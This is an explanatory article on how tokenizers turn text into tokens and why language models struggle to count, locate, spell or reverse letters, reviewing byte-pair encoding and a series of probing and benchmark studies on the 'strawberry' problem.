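# Tokenization and the limits of how language models perceive text

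## How text becomes tokens, and what a model receives

In 2024, large language models, the programs that write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual wrong answer was two, and the correct answer is three. An August 2024 blog post, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, reprints an exchange in which ChatGPT answered two and repeated the answer when the user asked if it was sure. When the user then asked about "straw" and "berry" separately, ChatGPT counted one r in the first and two in the second and added them to get three, but concluded that the combined word still had only two.

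A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each with a number. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a few bytes. People often blame this step for language models' odd failures. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a lecture by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, lists bad spelling, trouble reversing a string, mistakes in simple arithmetic and weak performance outside English. People also commonly blame it for bad rhymes. Tokenization explains some of these failures better than others, and judging each case takes some knowledge of what a tokenizer does and what information it leaves the model to work with.

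### From text to numbers

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text chunks, each with its own number. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries. GPT-4's has about 100,000 and GPT-4o's about 200,000. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Hello world" into two numbers, 15496 for "Hello" and 995 for "world" with the space before it.

The numbers serve only as labels, so 995 is no more closely related to 994 than to any other number. The model uses each one to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers in the smallest version and 1,600 in the largest. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them along with everything else in the model, only to make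 it better at predicting the next token.

GPT-2 then adds to each embedding a second list of numbers that marks the token's position in the sequence. It counts positions in tokens, so the fifth letter of a word has no position of its own unless it is a token by itself.

The lists then pass through the model's layers, where an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list. The last layer gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one entry and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token with no written intermediate steps. The number of layers is fixed, so the computation available before the next token does not increase for harder questions.

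### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could do little with names, compounds or other words outside that list. The researchers wanted a vocabulary of limited size that could still spell any word.

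Their method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The toy corpus in their published code has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of a word, and merges never cross it. The pairs e–s, s–t and t–dot each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". When pairs tie, the code merges the one it counted first.

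| Merge | Count | low (×5) | lower (×2) | newest (×6) | widest (×3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · |
| 1. e + s | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
| 2. es + t | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| 3. est + · | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 4. l + o | 7 | lo w · | lo w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
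| 5. lo + w | 7 | low · | low e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 6. n + e | 6 | low · | low e r · | ne w est· | w i d est· |
| 7. ne + w | 6 | low · | low e r · | new est· | w i d est· |
| 8. new + est· | 6 | low · | low e r · | newest· | w i d est· |
| 9. low + · | 5 | low· | low e r · | newest· | w i d est· |
| 10. w + i | 3 | low· | low e r · | newest· | wi d est· |

The vocabulary began with eleven symbols (ten letters and the dot) and now has twenty-one. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest", which never occurred in the corpus, becomes two tokens, low and est·.

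If the eleven starting symbols are numbered 0 to 10 and the merged ones 11 to 20, "lowest" becomes 15, 13 and "newest" becomes 18. The word "low" becomes 19, although the same letters at the start of "lower" become 15. Because "lower" is rare, its e and r remain separate symbols, while "newest" is a single number with no separate symbol for either e. Which letters keep their own symbols depends on how often a word occurred in the text that the tokenizer's builders used.

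GPT-2's tokenizer follows the same procedure with two changes. First, it starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and other characters take up to four. Radford and colleagues point out that starting from all the characters in Unicode, the international standard for writing systems, would have required more than 130,000 base symbols, whereas there are only 256 possible bytes. (The 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker make up the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.) Second, it stops letters from merging with punctuation, because they found that plain merging wasted entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They made an exception for spaces, because a space inside a token makes the encoding more compact.

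### The tokens of "strawberry"

In GPT-4's tokenizer the word "strawberry", standing alone, becomes three tokens: str, aw and berry, with the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* gives this split to explain the wrong answer. But its author had reproduced the mistake with GPT-4o, which uses a different tokenizer, and in GPT-4o's vocabulary "strawberry" after a space is one token, number 101830. In a sentence the word nearly always follows a space. So the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" reaches GPT-4o as eight numbers:

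5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830, 30

The token IDs stand for "How", "many", "R", "'s", "are", "in", "strawberry" and the question mark. "R" is 460 and "strawberry" is 101830, and nothing about the two numbers indicates that the word contains the letter, let alone three times.

Without the space, GPT-4o's tokenizer also splits the word into three pieces. It splits the word into four when it is in capitals after a space. Capitalization and spacing change the tokens for common words too. The software developer Simon Willison found that "The" is token 464 in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3, while "the" after a space is token 262. A reader sees these as the same word, but a model has to learn from usage that the two tokens are related.

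Tokenizers split text according to how frequently sequences of characters occur, so the pieces only sometimes match the parts a linguist would pick out. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) runs "antidisestablishmentarianism" through several tokenizers. GPT-3's produces "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism". GPT-4's divides "establishment" reasonably, into "establish" and "ment", but GPT-4o's divides it into "est" and "ablishment". None of them produces "anti" or "dis" as a token. Some tokens contain only part of a character. In a Japanese birthday greeting from the same guide, every tokenizer splits one of the characters across two tokens, neither of which is readable on its own.

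Another model, or the next version of the same model, may split the same text differently. In 2026, Willison found that the same input came to 5,039 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Why models use tokens

Feeding in characters or bytes directly would be simpler, but it would make the input much longer. According to *tiktoken*, OpenAI's open-source tokenizer, a token covers about four bytes on average. In standard attention, each position draws on all the earlier ones, so the number of pairs to compute grows roughly with the square of the length. A 4,000-byte text has about 8 million pairs when every byte is a position, and about half a million when the text is split into 1,000 tokens. A model can also handle only a limited number of positions at once. GPT-2's limit was 1,024, which is enough for a few pages of text in tokens but only a few paragraphs in bytes.

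Chunks also have the advantage of recurring across words. If "encoding" splits into "encod" and "ing", the same "ing" appears in thousands of other words, so the model can learn what it does to a verb. Radford and colleagues got worse results training directly on bytes than on larger units, though byte-level models, which have no vocabulary of larger chunks, have since improved.

Larger vocabularies shorten the text further, but they also make the model bigger. Every entry needs a row in the embedding table and another set of numbers in the final layer, which scores it as a possible next token. *Chapter 42*, an online textbook chapter on tokenizers, calculates that 100,000 entries add about 820 million adjustable numbers to a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the length used in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The rarer entries also get little training because they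 seldom turn up. Karpathy and Turgutlu add that a long token packs a lot of text into one position, and the forward pass may not have the capacity to process it all.

### What the input displays, what the model has learned, and what it uses

Tokenization preserves the letters in a text. OpenAI correctly describes the encoding as "reversible and lossless". Anyone with GPT-4o's vocabulary can look up token 101830 and find a space followed by ten letters, and the tokenizer does the same whenever it turns a model's output back into text. But the vocabulary and its spellings belong to the tokenizer. The model has only an embedding for each token, and nobody wrote the token's letters into it.

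*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) describes tokens as the bridge from raw text to the numbers a model can work with, and considers what the model doesn't receive. Its example is the shape of the letter c. A text-only model never receives the shape, though it can receive a description, such as an oval with a piece missing on the right. The model doesn't receive spelling directly either, because the tokenizer replaces the letters in the text with tokens. It can still learn spellings from training text that mentions how words are spelled.

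The same string can also reach a model as tokens that show its individual letters. In the toy vocabulary above, "newest" can be spelled as new and est· (17, 13) or as 18. The tokenizer always produces 18, which is called the canonical tokenization. Typing "strawberry" with spaces between the letters forces a different tokenization, with a token for each letter. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* reports that ChatGPT answered three when the word was typed this way, but that the trick had not always worked before.

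A model may miscount the letters in a word because the input doesn't show them, because the model hasn't learned how the token is spelled, or because it has learned the spelling but failed to use it. You can check the first cause by looking at the tokenizer's output. The other two are harder to establish, and people who argue about "strawberry" often confuse them.

In an example from Karpathy and Turgutlu, the string ".DefaultCellStyle", taken from programming code, is a single token for GPT-4. The model counted three l's in it (there are four), and produced a jumble when Karpathy asked it to reverse the string without tools. Karpathy then asked it to list the characters separated by spaces, and after that to reverse the list. GPT-4 got both right. It must have already learned the spelling, because the input had not shown the individual letters. Once the model wrote the letters out, each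 became a token in its context, and later forward passes could use them. A handful of attempts on one string is little evidence of how often models fail in this way, but it does rule out the simplest tokenization explanation, that GPT-4 failed because it had no access to the letters.

Besides asking a model to spell, researchers can study what it has learned with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states to test whether they contain a given piece of information. To test for the letter r, they could collect the embeddings of several thousand tokens, label each by whether its spelling includes an r, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it does much better than guessing on the tokens left out of training, the embeddings carry information about r, though the model may not use that information when counting letters. A failed probe shows even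 less, because the spelling may be represented in a later layer or in a form too complicated for a small classifier to detect.

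## How models learn the spelling of tokens they cannot see into

GPT-4 must have learned the letters of the token ".DefaultCellStyle" in training. Its training text also consisted of tokens, so that text must contain clues to their spelling.

A dictionary, spelling lesson or word game may spell a word out, printing "strawberry" and then "s t r a w b e r r y", where each letter has its own token. A model learns the spelling as it gets better at predicting the second version from the first. But such passages are rare, because people who can read a word seldom need its letters listed.

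Misspellings and variant forms are much more common. In the GPT tokenizer that Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) examined in *What do tokens know about their characters*, "dictionary" after a space is one token. Without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary", the plural after a space becomes "diction" and "aries", and the typo "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". These all appear in similar sentences, so a model predicts text better if it treats them as related. It could memorize each link separately, but Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that learning the letters is a more general solution because it also covers splits the model has never seen. They estimated that a common word of eight or more letters has an average of 213 different tokenizations in one sixth of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Capitals, spaces and punctuation account for about 13 of these, and most of the rest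 probably come from misspellings and variants.

The same variety means the model has to learn some words' spellings many times over. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spacing and punctuation. Together they use 22 distinct GPT-4 tokens. The word "apple" has 11 entries of its own in that vocabulary.

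Computer code provides indirect clues about spelling. If a program drops the first five characters of "strawberry" and a test expects the result to be "berry", the model has evidence about how the word ends. Code that converts text to capitals links the single token for "strawberry" to the four tokens of "STRAWBERRY". Grammar also helps, because a model that can recognize adverbs can guess that most of them contain a y.

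### Reading letters from embeddings

Two early experiments tested whether this spelling information ends up in a model's embeddings. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe on 32,000 tokens to spell each one from its embedding alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 31.8% of the test tokens exactly for RoBERTa-Large (a model that learns by filling in missing words), 32.9% for a medium-sized GPT-2, and 40.9% for AraBERT-Large (an Arabic model). With random numbers in place of embeddings, it spelled none.

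Some of that success came from easy cases. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" can spell "dogs" with almost no further learning if the two embeddings are similar. Itzhak and Levy therefore removed the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token from the training set, along with other forms of the same word. The scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5%. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "metrys" for "metals" and "Redd" for "Reed", but the probe spelled "find" as "wive".

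An embedding can score low on this test even when it is computed from letters. CharacterBERT computes its embeddings directly from the letters of each word, but with the easy cases removed, the probe spelled only 12.9% of its words, against 9.9% for the smaller RoBERTa.

Itzhak and Levy also tried teaching the spellings first. They trained a set of embeddings until a newly trained probe could spell 93.5% of held-out tokens from them, then used those embeddings to initialize a RoBERTa model. After 1,000 training steps, the model predicted text no better than one initialized with random embeddings. Either spelling is of little use for predicting text, or the model quickly learns as much of it as is useful.

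Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter, using equal numbers of tokens with and without it, so that guessing would score about 50. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), they reported an average score of 93.70, compared with 48.36 for random embeddings.

That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches only the result for the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, with the five easiest letters, all rare, scoring just over 93 and the hardest vowels scoring between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano also note that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do well by detecting length. When they matched lengths, the probe scored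 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, so the embeddings still contain a good deal of information about letters.

### Which clues matter

Kaushal and Mahowald tested the grammar explanation by giving a probe only a token's likely part of speech and whether it was a name. The best version scored 61.24, compared with 49.68 for a control, and did especially well on s and y, the letters of common English endings. Its overall score was well above chance but well below what the probe achieved with GPT-J's embeddings, so grammar explains only part of the result.

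They then tested the effect of varying how words are tokenized, using an older and simpler method of learning embeddings. With the standard GPT-J tokenizer, the letter probe scored 63.23. When they split 5% of the words in another valid way, such as "schematic" and "s" for "schematics", the score rose to 66.00. At 50% it fell to 62.33, probably because the small training set then contained too few examples of each token. The gain at 5% was modest but consistent across repeated runs.

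Sato and Sasano went further and trained small GPT-style models on altered text. In one version they replaced every token with a fixed random string, which kept the grammar but broke any link between a word's form and its meaning. In another they replaced every letter at random, so that no words were left at all. They trained each model once with BPE tokens and once with whole words as tokens, and then ran the letter probe:

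| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The 58.2% accuracy on random letters is surprising. Random letters have no meaning or grammar, so the information must come from the tokenizer. If it merges c and k early, for example, a token ending in c will seldom come before one starting with k, because the two letters would usually have merged. Which tokens occur side by side therefore gives information about the letters at their edges. To check this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with their own merge rules, which gave 62.4% on random letters. When they replaced the tokens with random ones of the same length, which destroyed these patterns, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

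English spelling patterns also provide clues to the letters within a word. Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became ent, erp, ris and e. The probe performed at chance on pieces that begin a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces, because the preceding letters limit what can follow. None of these experiments measures how much models learn from passages that spell words out, because Sato and Sasano did not remove such passages from the web text.

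### Where in the layers spelling appears

Later language models can spell most of their tokens when asked. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three worked examples and then asked them to spell a token of five or more lowercase letters. Llama 3 spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.86%.

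Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to name the letter at a given position. From the embeddings of the three models with large vocabularies, the probes named the first letter more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped with each later position, much faster than the models' own spelling accuracy did. So the researchers also probed the layers above the embeddings. To find the third letter of "token", for example, they took the model's internal state just after it had read "token: t o" and ran the probe on each layer. Accuracy generally rose a little in the early layers, dipped, and then jumped at what they call the breakthrough layer. In Llama 3, this layer is a little under halfway through the model.

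In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the original token was strongest. The model seems to first identify the task as spelling, then retrieve the next letter from the token. High accuracy in the last layers is unsurprising, since the model is about to output the letter.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings do not fully encode a token's characters. But the model can identify a token only by its embedding, so it must somehow use the embedding to recover the spelling. The later layers may store spellings as they store other facts, such as the capital of a country, and use the embedding to look them up. A small probe that has to generalize from one set of tokens to another would miss spellings stored this way.

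### Sudden or gradual learning

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied when this knowledge appears during training. They built an artificial language whose words were random strings of four, six or eight letters. Each word was a single token, and vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. They trained small models on 19 tasks using sentences of 16 words. Seven tasks involved only whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve required knowing the letters in each word, such as deleting every r or writing each word backwards.

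The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words. With 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 10 million parameters still showed no sharp rise after 750,000 training steps. A 45-million-parameter model needed 180,000 steps to reach it, and a 150-million-parameter model needed 81,000.

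Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a context *x* and the letters *c* of the word that appears in it, they define it as the average of

log [ *p*(*x*, *c*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*c*) ) ]

This value is zero when the context makes no difference to the probability of the letters. People rarely write about the letters in words, so Cosma and colleagues argue that the value is close to zero for ordinary text. They compare spelling to common sense, which writers also leave out because readers already have it.

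The formula doesn't quite express that argument. After "she poured cream over the", "strawberries" is a likely word, and anyone who guesses the word has also guessed its letters. If every word has one spelling, the context gives a lot of information about the letters, exactly as much as it gives about the word. But ordinary text lacks evidence that connects a token's number to its letters. The comparison with common sense still holds if the argument is read this way.

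Cosma and colleagues explain the suddenness with an idea from Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), whose *A Percolation Model of Emergence* compares sudden gains in a model's abilities to percolation. If you keep adding random links between scattered points, the points form small clusters at first, and then most of the clusters join into one network at a critical number of links. In their version, the points are tokens and letters, and each link is something the model has learned, such as that a certain token contains an r. Once there are enough links, the model begins to generalize.

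Their account predicts that the waiting time grows with the square root of the vocabulary size multiplied by the word length, so doubling the vocabulary should lengthen the wait by a factor of about 1.41. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 words raised the wait from 180,000 to 260,000 steps for the 45-million-parameter model, a factor of 1.44, and from 81,000 to 110,000 steps for the larger model, a factor of 1.36. These results fit the prediction well, but they only concern timing, and any other process with the same square-root relationship would fit them equally well.

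Other experiments found gradual learning. The letter probe on Sato and Sasano's main model already scored 61.4% at the first checkpoint they tested and reached 66.7% by the end of training. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split the same prompts into tokens in different ways and fed them to successive training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2. In all but the final layer, the internal states for the different splits grew more alike as training went on, though they never became identical.

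Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Cosma and colleagues marked an answer correct only if the whole output matched. If a model gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently, it will get about one in 850 sentences of 16 four-letter words entirely right. At 99%, it will get more than half of them right. Steady progress on letters can therefore look like a sudden jump on sentences. Cosma and colleagues accept that all-or-nothing scoring affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which the curves for less strict measures bent at the same points.

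Their random words also lack the clues that English provides. A model trained on English can learn that adverbs tend to contain a y long before it can spell one, but it has to learn a random string letter by letter. The late jump may therefore be better evidence of how models learn complete spellings than of how they gain partial knowledge of letters.

### A token that ChatGPT could spell only sometimes

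GPT-4o's vocabulary includes "riedenheit", the end of the German word *Zufriedenheit* (contentment). This string is one token directly after a quotation mark, but after a space it splits into three more common pieces, "r", "ieden" and "heit".

In 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to spell out "riedenheit", with the string in quotation marks, and it answered Z U F R I E D E N H E I T. Without the quotation marks, the string became three common tokens instead of one rare one, and ChatGPT correctly answered R I E D E N H E I T. A failure to learn the rare token's spelling doesn't fully explain the error, because ChatGPT also answered correctly when another user asked "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?", where the string was apparently a single token again.

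So the model could produce the letters, at least when the question was worded in certain ways. The token presumably appeared in its training data almost entirely inside *Zufriedenheit*, and the model may have learned to spell the whole word better than the fragment. Or it may have treated the fragment as a typo and corrected it. These were single replies, and ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on another try, but they suggest that a model can retrieve a memorized spelling for one question and fail to retrieve it for another. A model may have no spelling to retrieve for tokens that barely occurred in its training data.

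### Spelling backwards

Users also found that ChatGPT failed to reverse rare tokens such as "riedenheit" and "umpulan". Reversal can fail even when a model has direct access to the letters. Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's letters and their positions to the embeddings of a model with roughly 800 million parameters. The modified model improved at counting letters and naming the letter in a given position, but it scored zero on 100 reversal questions, the same as the unmodified model. Both models tended to give the ordinary spelling, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw".

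When a model spells forwards, each letter it writes helps it predict the next; after "whea", for example, t is easy to guess. To spell backwards, it has to start with the last letter, with no others to help. Hiraoka and Inui found that later letters are the hardest to recover from an embedding. Training text also contains far fewer reversed words than ordinary spellings. Hiraoka and Inui regard forward spelling as a skill that models learn separately and expect it not to carry over to reversing words or inserting letters, though they tested only forward spelling.

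Writing out the letters first helps, as with ".DefaultCellStyle". One user had GPT-3.5, an older model with a different tokenizer, spell "riedenheit", number its letters and copy the numbered list in reverse order. The model then joined the letters correctly into "tiehnedeir".

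## Counting and locating letters: how much is due to tokenization

The usual explanation for miscounted letters is that a model can't count what it can't see. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, point out that to count the r's in "strawberry", a model would have to know how many r's each token contains and add them up. (They give the tokens as "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's. Those pieces spell "strrawberry" and contain four, so people slip on this too.)

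In one test, GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 English words. It was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small set of examples: another 7,790 words, each labeled with its number of r's. Its error rate on the test words fell to 0.74%. The tokenizer had not changed, so a model can learn to count letters that its input doesn't show.

Conde and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned how many r's each token contains. But its error rate in counting m's also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, though none of the examples were about m's. GPT-4o could probably already locate most of the m's and needed only training in counting them. The error rate for the letter a barely changed, from 12.98% to 12.62%, and Conde and colleagues don't explain why.

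This result is still consistent with a weaker version of the explanation. Hiding letters inside tokens may make counting harder but not impossible, and may still cause most of the mistakes. If so, a model's errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word, and should be rarer when every letter has its own token.

### How errors depend on the word

In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) looked for the tokenizer's effect on models' answers. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public collection of text and asked seven models four kinds of question: how often a given letter occurs, how many different characters the string has, where a given letter first occurs, and where it last occurs. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the string out first. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024.

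| Accuracy (%) | Count a letter | Count different characters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81 | 45 | 54 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 43 | 34 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Average | 77 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

Counting a letter, the "strawberry" question, was the easiest of the four tasks. The scores probably overstate the models' ability, though, because most letters in a short string occur only once, so a model that usually guesses "one" will often be right. A letter's position is harder to guess because there are up to ten possibilities. Mistral 7B came last on the other three tasks but beat Llama 3.3 70B at counting.

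Uzan and Pinter then calculated how correct answers correlate with various properties of the word. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. For counting a letter, the correlation with the number of tokens averaged −0.05 across the models, and for GPT-4o it was 0.01. The correlation was stronger with the length of the word (−0.21) and strongest with the true count (−0.31). They conclude that neither the number of tokens nor their average length is a dominant factor.

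The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against tokenization as the cause than it looks. If two words have the same length, the one with more tokens has shorter tokens on average, so its letters should be easier to recover. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and longer words are harder. These two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation close to zero, and correlating one property at a time can't separate them.

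The tokenizer's effect is easier to see when models locate letters. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a long token, with a correlation of −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last, both stronger than the correlations with word length (−0.14 and −0.18). To locate a letter that is a token by itself, the model needs only the lengths of the tokens before it. If the letter is the fifth in an eight-letter token, the model also needs the order of the letters in that token, and Hiraoka and Inui's probes were less accurate for each later letter. The pattern is clearest for GPT-4o. Averaged over all seven models, the position of the letter's first appearance in the word mattered more than the length of its token.

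One way to separate the effect of length from that of tokenization is to compare strings of equal length that the tokenizer splits differently. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) did this with English words and random strings of letters. Random letters seldom form common chunks, so their tokens averaged 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for the English words. Eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters were tested on tasks such as giving the length of a string or recognizing a palindrome. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If familiarity with a word helped, the English words would have been easier.

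Shorter tokens seem to help, but most comparisons showed no detectable difference, partly because the larger models got nearly everything right. Larni and colleagues also report that when models gave the length of an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They attribute this to the tokenizer, but words of six tokens are usually long, and long words are harder however they are tokenized.

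### Whether the model already has the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that language models work out the letter count but then fail to report it. If so, it matters less that tokenization hides the letters. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer, so the models had a single forward pass in which to count.

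The 10,000 questions were split evenly among the answers one, two and three, so guessing would score about 33%. The models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" nearly every time, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Versions trained to follow instructions reached about 40%. Always answering "1" would score only about 33% here, which may partly explain why these scores are so much lower than CharBench's 77%.

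Datta and colleagues then trained probes to predict the count from the models' internal states, using different words for training and testing. The probes were over 80% accurate in most layers at the last token of the word, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

To find where the right answer gets lost, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They applied it to about 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the wrong answer's lead over the right one grew by about 9 percentage points in the final layer's attention step and by another 8 points in its feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2,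 nearly all of the change, about 7.5 points, came from the final feed-forward block.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer. But they chose questions the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to take the lead at some layer. States in earlier layers often don't yet resemble an answer, so one would expect that lead to appear late for many kinds of mistake, including those where the model never had the right count. They found more direct evidence by copying internal states from one prompt into another, which showed that a component in Qwen's last layer made the right answer less likely, although the effect was modest.

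A more basic problem is that a probe trained on thousands of correct letter counts may do a calculation that the model never does. The model's representations can contain enough information to determine the count even if the model hasn't computed it. The probe may also rely on shortcuts such as word length, the problem Sato and Sasano found with earlier letter probes.

Datta and colleagues considered the standard checks on probes unnecessary because no test word had appeared in training. This rules out memorized words, but the probes could still have relied on shortcuts. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) compared their own probes with predictors that received only the letter in question and facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. On ordinary counting questions, the probes did no better than these predictors.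 The probes showed a signal only on questions chosen to make the shortcuts useless. When the question was how many different letters a word contains, they did 8 to 10 percentage points better than always giving the most common answer. Because this study used different models and words, Datta and colleagues' probes may have found more than shortcuts, but their 80% still needs to be compared with the results of similar predictors.

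Acharya and colleagues also tested whether a model stores a fact about a word's letters or works it out when asked. They ran the same probes on the sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, which contains no question. In all 16 of their models, the word's own tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters, and about 70% of this was already in the embeddings. But the probes couldn't find the word's length at those tokens beyond what the shortcuts gave, though they found it at the end of a prompt that asked for it.

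Asking a question added information in the later layers, and added more in larger models. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the end of the prompt held less information about the last letter than the word itself did, but in a 14-billion-parameter model it held more. Datta and colleagues, however, saw no improvement between 2 and 9 billion parameters and describe the problem as structural. The trend in Acharya and colleagues' results suggests that larger models may overcome the problem, but that trend comes from questions other than how often a letter occurs.

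Information that is easy for a probe to find isn't always easy for a model to use. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) trained probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and recovered letter counts better from ordinary words than from random letters. Larni and colleagues' models usually did better on random strings, when there was any difference. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. A direct test would change the count inside a model and check whether its answer changes, but none of these researchers did that.

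### Counting when nothing is hidden

Another way to test whether tokenization causes the errors is to show the model the letters separately. Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, first asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the others scored between 27% and 61%. They then put spaces, dashes or commas between the letters, and in a separate test forced the tokenizer to make each letter its own token. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so Xu and Ma reject tokenization as the cause.

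Uzan and Pinter object that such inputs are longer and unlike anything in the models' training. Xu and Ma had partly anticipated this objection by testing the models on film reviews written as separate letters. The models could still tell positive reviews from negative ones with only a small loss of accuracy. But you can judge a review correctly after misreading half its words, while a single misread letter can spoil a count. A model that has nearly always received whole tokens has also had little practice at counting letters, even when they are given separately. The counting experiment therefore shows that separating the letters only at test time isn't enough, but it can't show how well a model would count if it had received letters throughout its training.

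Models can also miscount items that tokenization doesn't obscure. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five small models on counting the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times, separated by spaces. Each "apple" was exactly one token. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B output 8, and Llama 3.2 3B output 14. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B gave the correct count. Replacing the spaces with commas corrected two of the three wrong answers.

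Venkatesh traces the errors to a single feed-forward block late in each model. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 for ten, eleven and twelve apples. Replacing the block's output with its average from lists of different words changed those answers to 11, 11 and 13, which is good evidence that the block contributes to the error. The evidence that the model had the correct count all along is weaker. Venkatesh's probes predicted the count almost perfectly, but the prompts differed only in the number of apples, so a probe that detected prompt length would have done just as well.

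Long items don't seem to make lists harder to count either. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate on lists of random strings than on lists of items with about a quarter as many tokens. Some errors looked more like habitual answers. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model counted eleven items of several words each, it answered "twelve" 85% of the time.

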